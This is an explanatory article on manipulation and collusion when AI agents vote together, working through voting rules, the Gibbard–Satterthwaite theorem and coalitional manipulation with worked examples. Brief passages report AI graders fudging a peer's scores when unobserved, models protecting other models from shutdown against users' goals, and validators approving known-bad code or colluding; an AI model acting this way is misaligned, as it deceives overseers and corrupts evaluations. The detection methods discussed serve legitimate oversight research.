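# Strategic manipulation and collusion among AI agents that vote together

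## How AI agents vote, and what counts as manipulation or collusion

An AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with tools, that carries out a task with little supervision. Developers often give several agents the same task and then need to combine their outputs into one decision, commonly by voting. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), a survey of systems whose agents debate to reach an answer, lists majority voting, a single judge and consensus as the methods most of these systems use.

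Voting among AI agents raises problems that scholars have studied in human elections since the eighteenth century. A voter who understands how votes are counted can sometimes get a better result by misstating their preferences, and a few voters who coordinate their ballots can often gain more. AI agents can do both, but they can also produce the same tallies without manipulation or collusion, because models with similar training tend to give similar answers, including wrong ones.

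A *ballot* is what each agent submits in a vote, such as one name, a ranking, a list of acceptable options, or a grade. The *aggregation rule* is the fixed procedure that turns the ballots into one decision. It includes details such as how to break a tie, which can matter. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), agents whose vote is inconclusive talk for another round and vote again. If they run out of rounds, the first agent's solution stands, so that agent would benefit from a deadlock. A *sincere ballot* states what the agent actually prefers or believes.

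### Three kinds of vote

Sometimes the agents value the options differently, and no option is the correct one. In *Lark* (2025), a system that looks for strategies on behalf of several stakeholders, each stakeholder ranks the candidate strategies. The voting rule gives points by rank, weights some stakeholders more heavily than others, and picks the strategy with the highest total.

In other votes, the question has a correct answer and the agents try to find it. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) studies this kind of vote in medical diagnosis. Five agents each name the five most likely diseases from a list of 49, with a probability for each, and a voting rule combines the five ballots into one diagnosis. The agents are the same language model given five different prompts, one of which biases it towards common diseases and another towards rare ones.

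Agents also vote on each other's work. Panels of language models now check facts, review code and grade other models' answers, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) studied a panel of nine models from seven families. One of the panel's tasks was to pick the better of two responses. A *validator* is an agent whose vote helps decide whether another agent's output is accepted. If accepting bad code does more harm than rejecting good code, a designer may want to require four approvals out of five rather than a bare majority.

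In these approval votes, validators judge whether the code works, which is a question of fact, but they may also care what happens to the code or to the agent that wrote it.

### The rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* opens with an election in which 21 voters rank four candidates. Three rank them A, B, C, D; five rank them A, C, B, D; seven rank them B, D, C, A; and six rank them C, B, D, A. The table applies five common rules to those ballots.

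| Rule | How it picks a winner | Winner here |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Each voter names one option, and the option with the most votes wins. | A, with 8 votes |
| Approval | Each voter names every option it finds acceptable, and the option with the most approvals wins. | B, with 16 approvals, if each voter approves its top two |
| Borda count | With m options, each ballot gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second and so on down to 0, and the highest total wins. | B, with 44 points |
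| Instant runoff | The option with the fewest first places drops out and its ballots pass to their next choice, until one option has a majority. | B, by 13 to 8 over A |
| Copeland | Every pair of options meets in a majority vote, a win earns one point and a tie half a point, and the most points wins. | C, which beats all three others |

The same ballots elect three different candidates under different voting rules, and 13 of the 21 voters rank the plurality winner last. So a voter has to know which rule is in force to tell whether a false ballot would help.

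*Manipulation* means casting an insincere ballot that gets the voter a result it prefers to the one its sincere ballot would bring. The standard human example is the American presidential election of 2000, in which many people who liked Ralph Nader best voted for their second choice, typically Al Gore. In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) define manipulation by holding everyone else's ballots fixed and comparing the winner under the voter's sincere ballot with the winner under the ballot in question. The ballot is a manipulation only if the voter's true ranking puts the second winner higher, so a false ballot that changes nothing or backfires does not count.

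A voting rule is *strategy-proof* if no voter can gain by misreporting its preferences. With only two options and a simple majority, a voter that cares about the result has no reason to vote for the one it likes less. With three or more options, almost no rule is strategy-proof, by a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. Designers of AI systems sometimes overlook this. *Lark* describes its weighted Borda count as robust to strategic manipulation, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a five-voter Borda election in which one voter makes its favourite win by reordering the candidates it ranks below that favourite.

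The definition of manipulation depends on knowing which ballot is sincere. This is easy to determine when voters rank the options, but not in approval voting, where a voter that approves only its favourite and one that approves its top three may both be honestly reporting which options they find acceptable. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues define the sincere approval ballot as one that approves the top half of the voter's ranking, rounded up. A different cut-off would change which ballots count as manipulation.

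Whoever chooses the questions and their order can also manipulate a vote, even when every voter is sincere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which three voters rank four options as B, D, C, A; A, B, D, C; and C, A, B, D. All three prefer B to D. A chair who wants D can still get it by holding a vote between A and B (A wins), then between A and C (C wins), then between C and D (D wins). In a system where one AI agent coordinates the rest, the coordinator has the chair's power. This agenda control calls for different safeguards from false ballots, because auditing the ballots would not reveal it.

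### Votes about facts

When agents vote on what they want, one can judge the outcome only by whether the procedure treated the voters fairly, because nothing outside the vote makes it right or wrong. When they vote on a fact, one can check the outcome against the world, and it can be wrong even if the procedure was fair. Agreement on a factual claim is also some evidence that the claim is true, whereas agreement on a preference shows only that the option is popular.

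The Condorcet jury theorem, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, addresses how much evidence a majority vote gives about which of two answers is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it with two conditions. Each voter must have the same probability of being right, greater than one half, and the voters must be independent, so that learning that one of them is right does not change the probability that another is. Under these conditions, the probability that a majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting odd sizes only) and approaches certainty.

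If five independent agents are each right 80% of the time, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 0.328. The chance that exactly four are right is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 0.410, and the chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2², or about 0.205. These add up to about 0.942, so the majority is right about 94% of the time.

That figure describes the committee before anyone has voted. After the vote, the probability that the majority is right depends on its margin, as *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out. If each voter is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)^d). For the five agents, a unanimous vote is right 99.9% of the time, but a three-to-two vote is right only 80% of the time, no better than a single agent. A single false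 ballot can also change the result only when the vote is close.

Independence is the condition that AI agents are most obviously likely to violate. Secret ballots don't guarantee it, because voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes when the same evidence, concepts or distractions affect them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these influences common causes. Language models share many of them, such as overlapping training data, the same prompt or the same misleading document. In the extreme case, where five copies are each right 80% of the time and always give the same answer, the majority is also right 80% of the time, no more often than a single copy.

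Agents that all want the correct answer can still have a reason to misreport what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a juror on a panel of nine who believes the defendant is guilty but realizes that their vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. In that case, four competent colleagues think the defendant is innocent, which gives the juror more doubt than before, perhaps enough to acquit. The juror therefore votes "innocent". If all nine jurors believe the defendant is guilty and reason this way, they unanimously acquit.

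The argument is unstable because each juror assumes that the others are voting sincerely. It also fails if voters place even a little value on saying what they think, and instructing an AI agent to report its own judgment might have the same effect. Still, it is a useful example of manipulation that is not hostile to the group. The juror's ballot fits the definition even though the juror wants exactly what the court wants, because manipulation is defined by the relation between a ballot, a belief or preference, and a result.

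### Four explanations for one tally

Suppose five agents review a software change and approve it by three votes to two. That result could have at least four different explanations.

The three agents may have read the change carefully and found it sound, which is an honest shared opinion. They may also have read it carefully and missed the same bug, because they derive from the same model or because a confidently worded comment in the code misled them all. Such shared errors are common enough to worry about. Kohli found all nine models wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Another possibility is that two agents found the change sound while the third saw the bug and approved anyway, because its instructions reward it for finished work. This is manipulation by one agent, since its sincere vote would have blocked the change. Finally,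 the three may have agreed to approve one another's code regardless of its quality, which is collusion.

Honest opinion, shared error and collusion all produce *correlated votes*, meaning votes that go the same way more often than independent votes would. Correlation alone therefore cannot prove collusion, and most of the useful evidence comes from sources other than the vote count.

Telling a sound opinion from a shared error requires checking whether the software works, either by running it or by asking a reviewer with a different background. In a vote on preferences there is no equivalent check, except when the agents are wrong about what an option would lead to.

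When an agent votes manipulatively, its ballot differs from its own assessment. An investigator can check for this by asking the agent about the same code when its answer decides nothing, then comparing the answer with the ballot. A better test keeps the code fixed and changes what the agent stands to gain, since a sincere reviewer's verdict should not change with the reward. The investigator can also vary whether the agent seems to be under observation. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes grader models that made a show of accuracy when they apparently thought humans were watching and fudged a peer's scores when they did not. An agent may also state a motive outright in its written reasoning, though it can act on a motive that it never writes down.

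*Collusion* is coordination towards an aim that the group's rule or task was not meant to serve, so showing it requires evidence of both coordination and purpose. Agents that choose their ballots jointly form a *coalition*, or voting bloc, which is not wrong in itself. For example, three reviewers serve the task when they openly divide the files among themselves and then each vote based on what all three found. The natural place to look for evidence of collusion is the agents' messages, especially those in a *private channel*, which some agents share and the rest of the group cannot read. Investigators can also rerun the vote with each agent in isolation. An error the agents share should persist, while the effect of a deal made during the discussion should disappear. However, one owner may have given all the agents the same instruction beforehand, and its effect could also persist in isolation,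 so investigators need the prompts as well as the messages.

A long series of vote tallies is more informative than a single tally, particularly if it records who wrote what. Three agents look suspicious if they approve each other's code far more often than equally good code from outsiders. But this could also happen without collusion, because models with similar training may write in a similar style and prefer code in that style.

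### Whether a language model has a preference to misreport

All of this assumes that an agent has a belief or preference that it can misreport on its ballot. Saying that a language model has a belief or preference can mean several things, and each requires different evidence.

An AI agent's preference is clearest when someone assigns it. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues write the preference into the prompt. They give the model its "true" ranking, everyone else's ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, and then vary one framing sentence. One version asks the model to vote according to its true ranking, another tells it to get the best winner it can, a third reminds it that honest voting is important, and a fourth casts it as an expert in voting theory who must find the best ballot. The sincere ballot is therefore known, at least for rules that use rankings. A model that casts a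 false ballot because the prompt asked for the best winner shows that it can work out a manipulation and follow instructions, but this isn't evidence of any inclination of its own to deceive. If a company gives its purchasing agent the same instruction, the false ballot reflects the company's preference.

A role is vaguer. A prompt may tell an agent to represent the finance department without saying how finance would rank the options, so the model has to fill in the ranking itself. Rewording the prompt may well change that ranking. Before calling the agent's ballot insincere, one would want to ask it the question many times, in different words, to see whether its ranking is stable. If it isn't, the agent has no settled preference to misrepresent, and a strange vote is probably noise.

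Training may also give agents leanings that nobody asked for. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that models sometimes protect another model when no user has asked them to, even where this overrides the user's own goals. A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, found no significant difference between protecting an AI agent from shutdown and protecting a human employee from being fired. A general reluctance to see a colleague removed would therefore fit the results about as well as loyalty among AIs.

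Anyone running a committee of agents can remove the instruction or role and see whether the false ballots stop. If they do, rewriting the prompt is enough to fix the problem. If they continue, the tendency comes from the model, and adding more copies of it would add more votes with the same tendency.

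## One false ballot in a committee of five agents

Five agents have to choose one of four options, A, B, C and D. Each agent ranks all four, and the committee decides by Borda count, so a ballot gives its options 3, 2, 1 and 0 points from first place to last. Suppose these are their sincere rankings.

| Agent | Sincere ranking | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABCD | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
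| 2 | ABCD | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | BACD | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | BADC | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | CABD | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 12 | 11 | 6 | 1 |

A wins by one point. Agent 3 likes B best and cannot give it any more points, but it can take points away from A. If it reports BCDA, A drops to 10, B still has 11, and B wins. A milder lie, BCAD, takes only one point from A, so A and B tie at 11 and the result depends on how the committee breaks ties.

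Agent 4 could get the same result by reporting BDCA. The other three agents have nothing to gain. Agents 1 and 2 already have their favourite, and agent 5 has already given C all the points it can.

The problem grows when several agents cast false ballots. Suppose agent 1 expects agent 3's false ballot and puts B last, reporting ACDB. A then leads B again, 10 to 9. Agent 4 responds by reporting BDCA, which lowers A to 8 and leaves B and C tied on 9. If agent 2 also puts its main rival last, the ballots are ACDB, ACDB, BCDA, BDCA and CABD, and the totals are A 8, B 7, C 10 and D 5. C wins, though four of the five agents truly rank it third or last. Each of the four false ballots took two points from A or B and gave one of them to C, whose total rose from 6 to 10.

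An agent that saw the other ballots would not cast the last of these false ballots, because it makes an option the agent dislikes win. The bad result happens when all four agents lie at once without seeing one another's ballots. Agents 3 and 4 lie to make B win, and agents 1 and 2 lie to protect A. Any one of the four could have prevented this result by voting sincerely. For example, if only agent 4 does so, A wins 10 to 9.

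Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give other reasons to worry about manipulation. False ballots hide how popular an option really is, which matters if the committee will vote again. Voters who know less about the others have less influence. And everyone puts effort into working out how to vote that could have gone into something else. In a committee that mixes strong and weak models, the agent best at predicting the others would gain influence even if it had no special knowledge of the question. Conitzer and Walsh acknowledge that some scholars think the worry is overdone. Agent 3's lie on its own did little harm, since B was only a point behind.

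### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Satterthwaite (1974), in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, independently proved that replacing the Borda count with another voting rule doesn't solve the problem.

Their theorem covers any rule that takes a ranking of the options from each of a finite number of voters and, without using chance, picks exactly one winner for every possible combination of rankings. If at least three options can win, then either the rule has a dictator or some voter can manipulate the vote under at least one combination of sincere rankings. A dictator is a voter who always gets its first choice among the options that can win.

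"Every possible combination" means that voters may have any preferences. "Exactly one winner" means that the rule includes a way to break ties. The theorem does not require the rule to treat voters or options equally, so it also applies to rules that give some agents more weight.

The count of three includes only options that can win. By the fuller statement of the theorem that Gibbard (1977) gives in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, a rule that bars D from winning but leaves A, B and C possible is still either dictatorial or manipulable. Conitzer and Walsh state the theorem with an exception for rules under which some option never wins, which might suggest that a designer could avoid the problem by barring D. Gibbard's result also holds whether or not voters may rank two options as equal.

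### A proof

Gibbard and Satterthwaite both used Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite* (Nipkow, 2026) derives their result from Arrow's in a form that a computer can check. The more direct argument below is close to the one in *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (Reny, 2001), which proves both results at once.

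Suppose the committee uses a strategy-proof rule under which any of the four options can win. We want to show that one agent must be a dictator.

If A wins under a strategy-proof rule and one agent then changes its ballot, A still wins as long as every option the agent had ranked below A stays below A. If the change made another option X win instead, the old ballot must have ranked X below A, because otherwise an agent whose sincere ranking was the old ballot would gain by submitting the new one. X is therefore below A on the new ballot too. But then an agent whose sincere ranking was the new ballot would gain by submitting the old one, which is also impossible under a strategy-proof rule.

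The same holds for any other winner, and three things follow.

- If every agent ranks an option first, it wins. Some set of ballots makes it win, and moving it to the top of each of them keeps it winning, however the agents order the rest.
- If every agent ranks C above B, B cannot win. If it did, it would go on winning after every agent moved C to the top, when C has to win.
- If an agent swaps two neighbouring options, the winner either stays the same or changes from one of those two to the other. The swap changes nothing about which options stand below a third option, so a third option that wins before the swap also wins after it, and the reverse.

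Now suppose all five agents report ACDB, so that A wins. We go through the agents in order, raising B to the top of each ballot. Once B is first on every ballot, it wins, so the winner must change from A to B at some agent's ballot. Suppose this happens at agent 3, just as B passes A. The first two rows of the table show the ballots immediately before and after this change.

| Row | Agents 1 and 2 | Agent 3 | Agents 4 and 5 | Winner |
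|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BACD | ABCD | ACDB | A |
| 2 | BACD | BACD | ACDB | B |
| 3 | BCDA | BACD | CDAB | B |
| 4 | BCDA | ABCD | CDAB | A |
| 5 | DCBA | ACBD | DCAB | A |
| 6 | DCBA | ACBD | DCBA | A |

In row 3, the other four agents move A down. Nothing has risen above B, so B still wins.

In row 4, agent 3 swaps A and B back, so the winner is A or B. If B won in row 4, B would also win in row 1, because going from row 4 to row 1 moves nothing above B. But A wins in row 1, so A also wins in row 4.

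Row 5 reorders the other options without lifting any of them above A, and A still wins.

In row 6, agents 4 and 5 swap A and B at the bottom of their ballots, so the winner is again A or B. Every agent now ranks C above B, which rules B out, so A wins.

So A wins in row 6, although agent 3 ranks it first and all the others rank it last. By the fact at the start, A must win whenever agent 3 ranks it first, whatever the others do. The same argument shows that for each of the other options, some agent can impose it. This must be the same agent for every option, because if agent 3 could impose A and agent 4 could impose B, they could both do so at once and there would be two winners. Agent 3 can therefore impose any option, which makes it a dictator.

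The proof doesn't depend on having exactly five agents or four options, but the last row needs C. Without a third option the proof must fail, because a majority vote between two options is strategy-proof.

### What the theorem leaves open

The five agents can submit 24⁵ combinations of rankings, or about eight million. The theorem guarantees that an agent can gain by lying in at least one of them, but not how many more there are. A small change in one agent's ranking can remove the opportunity. If agent 5's sincere ranking were ACBD instead of CABD, A would lead 13 to 11. Agent 3's false ballot would then produce only a tie at 11, and if ties go to the option earlier in the alphabet, agent 3 would gain nothing.

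The theorem also doesn't show how hard manipulation is to carry out, as *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out in a study of AI leaderboards. With four options an agent can try all 24 rankings, but under some rules the search becomes very hard as the number of options grows. The theorem also doesn't imply that an agent will cast a false ballot whenever one would help it. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues treat that as a separate question that only experiments can answer. They test whether a model finds the ballot that helps it when the election is described in ordinary language.

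### Two options, or one voter

A designer who wants a strategy-proof rule has to give up one of the theorem's conditions. The simplest way is to limit the vote to two options. Majority voting then gives no agent a reason to lie, but someone has to choose the two options, and that choice may affect the outcome more than the vote does.

Splitting a choice into a series of two-way votes does not prevent strategic voting, because the series still has more than two possible outcomes. In the earlier example, where the chair got D by choosing the order of the votes, the voter who ranked the options C, A, B, D got its worst result. It could have avoided this by voting for B over A in the first round, against its own preference. B would then have beaten A, C and D in turn.

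Another way to remove the incentive to lie is to make one agent a dictator. If the committee always adopts agent 1's first choice, agent 1 has no reason to lie, and neither do the others, because their ballots have no effect. But the committee then loses the benefits of combining several agents' votes. In a vote about a fact, these include the extra accuracy that a majority of competent, independent agents can bring.

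When agents may rank options as equal, a slightly milder form of dictatorship is also strategy-proof. Gibbard describes a dictator with a "prime henchman", who chooses only among the options that the dictator likes equally well.

### Drawing lots

The 1973 theorem covers only rules without chance. Gibbard's 1977 paper covers rules that use the rankings to set each option's probability of winning. It gives some examples of strategy-proof rules of this kind, which Gibbard calls unattractive.

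One is the random ballot, which draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice. In the committee, A and B each have a 40% chance and C has a 20% chance. Agent 3 now gains nothing from a false ballot, because only its first choice can matter, and naming anything but its real favourite, B, would only lower B's chance. But C keeps its 20% chance even though four of the five members rank it third or last. That might be tolerable for many small decisions, where the luck evens out, but it is harder to accept for a single irreversible decision.

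Another of Gibbard's example rules draws two options at random and decides between them by majority, using the ballots already cast. An agent that misreports how it ranks two options can change the result only by making the one it likes less win. On the committee's sincere ballots, A beats every other option, B beats C and D, and C beats D. There are six possible pairs, so A wins with probability 1/2, B with 1/3 and C with 1/6. This rule takes more account of the ballots than drawing a single ballot does, but it may draw two options that everyone ranks below a third.

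Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof voting rule that uses chance is a probability mixture of two crude types. He calls a rule *unilateral* if only one voter's ballot can affect the result, and *duple* if only two fixed options can ever win. In effect, the mixture randomly picks either one voter, ignoring all other ballots, or two options, ignoring all other options. A rule that finds the best options sensibly and uses chance only to break ties is therefore not strategy-proof unless it amounts to such a mixture.

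Gibbard counts a randomized voting rule as strategy-proof only if lying never raises a voter's expected value, under any values that fit its sincere ranking. The definition is this strict because a ranking does not determine which lotteries a voter prefers. Conitzer and Walsh give the example of a voter who ranks three options a, b, c. With values of 3, 2 and 0, it prefers b for certain to an even chance of a or c, which is worth 1.5. With values of 3, 1 and 0, it prefers the gamble. A designer who knew more about what the agents value could use a less strict definition.

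A unilateral or duple rule can still reward lying. For example, a rule that always elects agent 1's last choice is unilateral, but agent 1 would lie about its ranking. Gibbard's full theorem therefore adds two conditions on the rules in the mixture. Moving an option up a ballot must never lower its chance of winning, and reordering a ballot's top k options, for any k, must not change the total chance that one of them wins.

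Two further results narrow the choice of strategy-proof rules when there are at least three options. If a rule must give no chance to an option that every voter ranks below the same other option, only mixtures of dictators remain. The random ballot is the mixture that gives each voter an equal chance. If instead the rule must never produce a lottery when every voter would prefer a different one, only a dictatorship remains. The random ballot fails this second condition because it cannot choose a compromise that no voter ranks first. For example, suppose two agents have opposite first choices, each worth 1 to one agent and 0 to the other, and both value a third option at 0.9. The random ballot is worth an average of 0.5 to each agent, but both would prefer the third option, which has no chance of being chosen.

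### Options on a line

All these results assume that the agents may have any preferences, which is too pessimistic for some questions. If the committee is setting a budget, an agent that wants 60 will normally prefer 50 to 40, and 70 to 80. Its preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the options lie on a line in an agreed order, and each agent has one favorite point and, on each side of it, likes options less the further away they are.

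Suppose the five agents want 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90, and the committee takes the mean of their reports. If all five report truthfully, the result is 42. The agent that wants 60 can get exactly 60 by reporting 150, because the reports then add up to 300. Capping reports at 100 would limit the damage but not remove the incentive, since the agent could still raise the mean to 50. The other agents can misreport too. Without a cap, the agent that wants 10 could respond to the report of 150 by reporting −240, which would bring the mean down to 10.

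The median is the middle report, here 30. The agent that wants 60 cannot bring the median closer to 60 by misreporting. Any report above 30 leaves the median where it is, and any report below 30 can only lower it. If the agent reports 25, the median becomes 25. Similarly, an agent that wants less than 30 can only raise the median or leave it unchanged, and the agent that wants 30 already has it.

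*Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits the idea to Duncan Black, who showed in 1948 that the median rule is strategy-proof and that its winner beats every other option in a majority vote. In the example, three of the five agents prefer 30 to anything higher, and three prefer it to anything lower.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out which other rules have this property when each agent reports only its best point. If the rule must also treat the agents alike and never choose a point that they would all agree to move away from, it has to be a median too, possibly with fixed ballots added, as long as there are fewer of these than agents. With five agents, four fixed ballots at 0 make the lowest request win, which is 10 in the example. With three at 0 and one at 100, the second-lowest wins, which is 20. A designer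 can therefore lean towards caution without giving any agent a reason to lie.

The committee's rankings of A, B, C and D are also single-peaked if the options are placed in the order C, A, B, D. For example, C could mean leaving a system alone, and A, B and D could be increasingly large changes to it. From left to right, the agents' first choices are C, A, A, B and B. The median is A, and agent 3 cannot change it. Its false Borda ballot, BCDA, is not single-peaked in this order, because it ranks A below C although A lies between C and B.

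Rejecting such ballots as false would not help under the Borda count. An agent whose sincere preferences don't fit the line would then have to misreport them to vote at all, as Conitzer and Walsh point out.

The median is guaranteed to resist manipulation only if the assumption is true. If one more agent ranked A last, no line would fit the committee. An option that any agent ranks last has to be at one end of the line, and C, D and A can't all be at the ends. The assumption can also fail for budgets. Suppose the agent that wants 90 has a project that is useless without full funding. If it can't have 90, it would rather spend as little as possible. Its sincere report of 90 gives a median of 30, but if it reports 0, the median falls to 20, which it prefers.

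The median also doesn't depend on how far the other reports are from it. It would still be 30 if the two highest were 35 and 40 instead of 60 and 90.

### Scores, approvals and other ballots

AI agents often submit something other than a ranking, such as a score out of ten, a list of acceptable answers or a series of bids. Gibbard's 1973 work covers these too, because he derived the result about rankings from a more general theorem about what he called game forms, which are procedures where each participant chooses an action and the combination of actions determines the outcome. An action can be a score, a bid or even a complete plan for several rounds of discussion and voting.

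A *dominant* strategy is an action that serves a participant at least as well as any other, whatever the rest do. Gibbard proved that if a game form without chance has at least three possible outcomes and no dictator, at least one participant will have no dominant strategy under some preferences. That participant's best action then depends on what the others do.

With approval voting, an agent can vote strategically without lying. Suppose agent 3 ranks the options BACD and votes last, with ties going to the option earlier in the alphabet. If the other four agents have given A and B two approvals each and C one, agent 3 should approve B alone, because also approving A would create a tie that A wins. If they have instead given C three approvals, A two and B none, B can't win, and agent 3 should approve A to stop C. Approving only B and approving both A and B can each be sincere, but no ballot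 is best in both cases, so agent 3 has to know how the others voted to choose between them.

Richer ballots therefore do not prevent manipulation. A score carries more information than a ranking, but it also gives an agent more ways to exaggerate, as the agent that reported 150 did.

### Rules that return several winners

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem requires exactly one winner, so it does not cover committees that produce a shortlist or report a tie. Duggan and Schwartz (2000), in *Strategic manipulability without resoluteness or shared beliefs*, call this a real gap. Ordinary voting rules allow ties, and often nobody can predict how a tie will be resolved, so a voter might have an opportunity to manipulate and not know it.

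A gain is hard to define because an agent's ranking of single options does not settle how it ranks sets of them. Duggan and Schwartz use a demanding test. Whatever chances the agent assigns to the winners in the old set and to those in the new one, some values consistent with its sincere ranking must make the new set better on average. The new set passes this test exactly when it has a better best member or a better worst member than the old one.

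They then prove that with three or more options and strict rankings, no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- no agent can ever manipulate the result, by the test just described;
- every option is among the winners for some combination of ballots;
- no agent's first choice is always the only winner;
- there is a single winner whenever all the agents but one submit the same ranking, with X first and Y second, and the last agent submits either that ranking or the same one with X and Y exchanged.

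Agent 3's milder lie, the ballot BCAD, is an example. If the Borda committee reports ties instead of breaking them, A wins alone when every ballot is sincere, but A and B tie when Agent 3 submits BCAD. Agent 3 prefers B to A, so the lie leaves it better off if B has any chance of winning the tie.

The last condition, which Duggan and Schwartz call residual resoluteness, excludes a rule under which no agent can gain by lying. That rule returns every option that at least one agent ranks first. In the example it returns A, B and C, so the committee has barely decided anything. The method of choosing among the three is then part of the procedure. If that method is a fixed order, the original theorem applies to the whole procedure, and if it is a lottery, Gibbard's theorem on lotteries applies.

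Defining a gain differently can change the result. Duggan and Schwartz consider a stricter test, which counts a lie as a gain only if a single set of values favours it for all possible chances. Under this test, a rule for three agents and three options can meet all four conditions. The rule elects the option that beats every other in a majority vote, if there is one, and otherwise returns all three. Conitzer and Walsh mention other positive results of this kind, but these also depend on leaving the final choice unspecified and on voters responding to that uncertainty in a particular way.

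### What an agent needs to know

Under the Borda count, agent 3 needs to know only the point totals from the other four ballots, which are A 10, B 8, C 5 and D 1. Whether a false ballot helps depends mainly on A's lead over B, which is 2 here. If ties go to the option earlier in the alphabet, the false ballot BCDA helps agent 3 when this lead is 1 or 2 and C is well behind. If A has no lead, B wins with a sincere ballot. If A's lead is 3 or more, A wins whatever agent 3 does.

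The agent also needs to know the voting rule and how it breaks ties. Under plurality, A and B would have two votes each and C one. If ties went to A, no agent could gain by lying, but if ties went to B, agent 5 could vote for A, its second choice, instead of C, and A would win by three votes to two. Changing the rule therefore changes which agent can gain by lying, and the tie-break determines whether any agent can.

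How much an agent knows about the other ballots depends on how the system collects the votes. In an open vote taken in turn, each agent sees the ballots cast before its own, so only the last agent sees all the others. A discussion before the vote may reveal most of the ballots. An agent that runs on the same model as the others might predict their ballots by working out how it would vote in their place. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues give their models all the other ballots to test reasoning about the rule separately from guesswork about the other voters. This makes the task easier than in a secret ballot.

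The Borda count is still not strategy-proof when ballots are secret, but an agent that lies risks a worse result. Suppose agent 3 values B at 3, A at 2 and C at 1. Its false ballot might change the winner from A to B, a gain of 1, or from A to C, a loss of 1. If those are the only changes it could cause, lying is worthwhile whenever the change to B is more likely than the change to C. An agent that serves on the same committee every day could estimate both chances from past votes, if it can see them.

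## Voting blocs and copied agents

In the original committee, agent 3 could elect B on its own because A led by only one point. If agent 5 now ranks the options ACDB and the others keep their rankings, A's lead grows to three points.

| Ballots | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sincere | 13 | 10 | 5 | 2 | A |
| Agent 3 reports BCDA | 11 | 10 | 6 | 3 | A |
| Agent 4 reports BDCA | 11 | 10 | 6 | 3 | A |
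| Both false ballots | 9 | 10 | 7 | 4 | B |

Agents 1, 2 and 5 have nothing to gain, since A is their favourite. Agents 3 and 4 can each take two points from A by ranking it last. Neither can change the winner alone, but together they make B win. Both must rank A last for B to win outright. If agent 3 ranked A third instead, reporting BCAD, A and B would tie at 10.

In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026), a set of sincere ballots is open to *coalitional manipulation* if some voters can change their ballots to elect an option they all prefer to the original winner. A voting rule is *group strategy-proof* if no set of sincere ballots is open to such manipulation.

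*Incentives and Efficiency in Constrained Allocation Mechanisms* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of group strategy-proofness, which also rules out manipulations where one member gains and the others lose nothing. The strong and ordinary versions are equivalent when there is a single winner and nobody ranks two options as equal. The distinction matters if some agents don't care about the result, because they can join a bloc without ending up worse off.

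A single agent is a coalition of one, so a group strategy-proof rule must also be strategy-proof, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to it. The exceptions to that theorem are fairly resistant to manipulation by blocs. In a majority vote between two options, the losing side has already cast all its votes for the option it prefers, so it can't change the result by coordinating. *On the relation between Preference Reversal and Strategy-Proofness* (2021) cites a more general result, that any strategy-proof rule with at most three possible outcomes is also group strategy-proof.

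The median also resists blocs. In the earlier budget example, the agents wanted 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90, and the median was 30. To raise it, a bloc would need one of the three agents that want 30 or less to report more, and that agent would get a result it likes less. But this protection can be lost when each agent reports a range, such as 20 to 40, and the committee must settle on one range. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) proves that no rule for this task can be group strategy-proof, treat two or more agents alike and also be efficient, meaning that it never picks a range when another would be better for some agents and worse for none.

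### How large a bloc has to be

Two agents out of five is a large bloc, but a much smaller share can be enough in a big electorate. Suppose 10,000 agents vote by plurality among A, B and C, and each is equally likely to vote for any of them. The gap between two options is then typically about 80 votes. If A comes first and B second, the agents that like C best but prefer B to A can elect B by switching to it. There are probably more than 1,600 of these agents, and about 100 switched votes are usually enough to change the result.

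The gap grows only with the square root of the number of voters, because independent choices largely cancel out. That square root is 10% of the electorate with 100 voters, 1% with 10,000 and 0.1% with a million.

As the number of voters n grows, a bloc much smaller than √n almost never has any power over the result, while one much larger can almost always elect whichever option it likes. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) credits Procaccia and Rosenschein with the first result of this kind, which Xia and Conitzer extended to almost all common voting rules. Mossel and colleagues proved that the chance of success for a bloc of c√n voters rises smoothly with c instead of jumping at some critical size.

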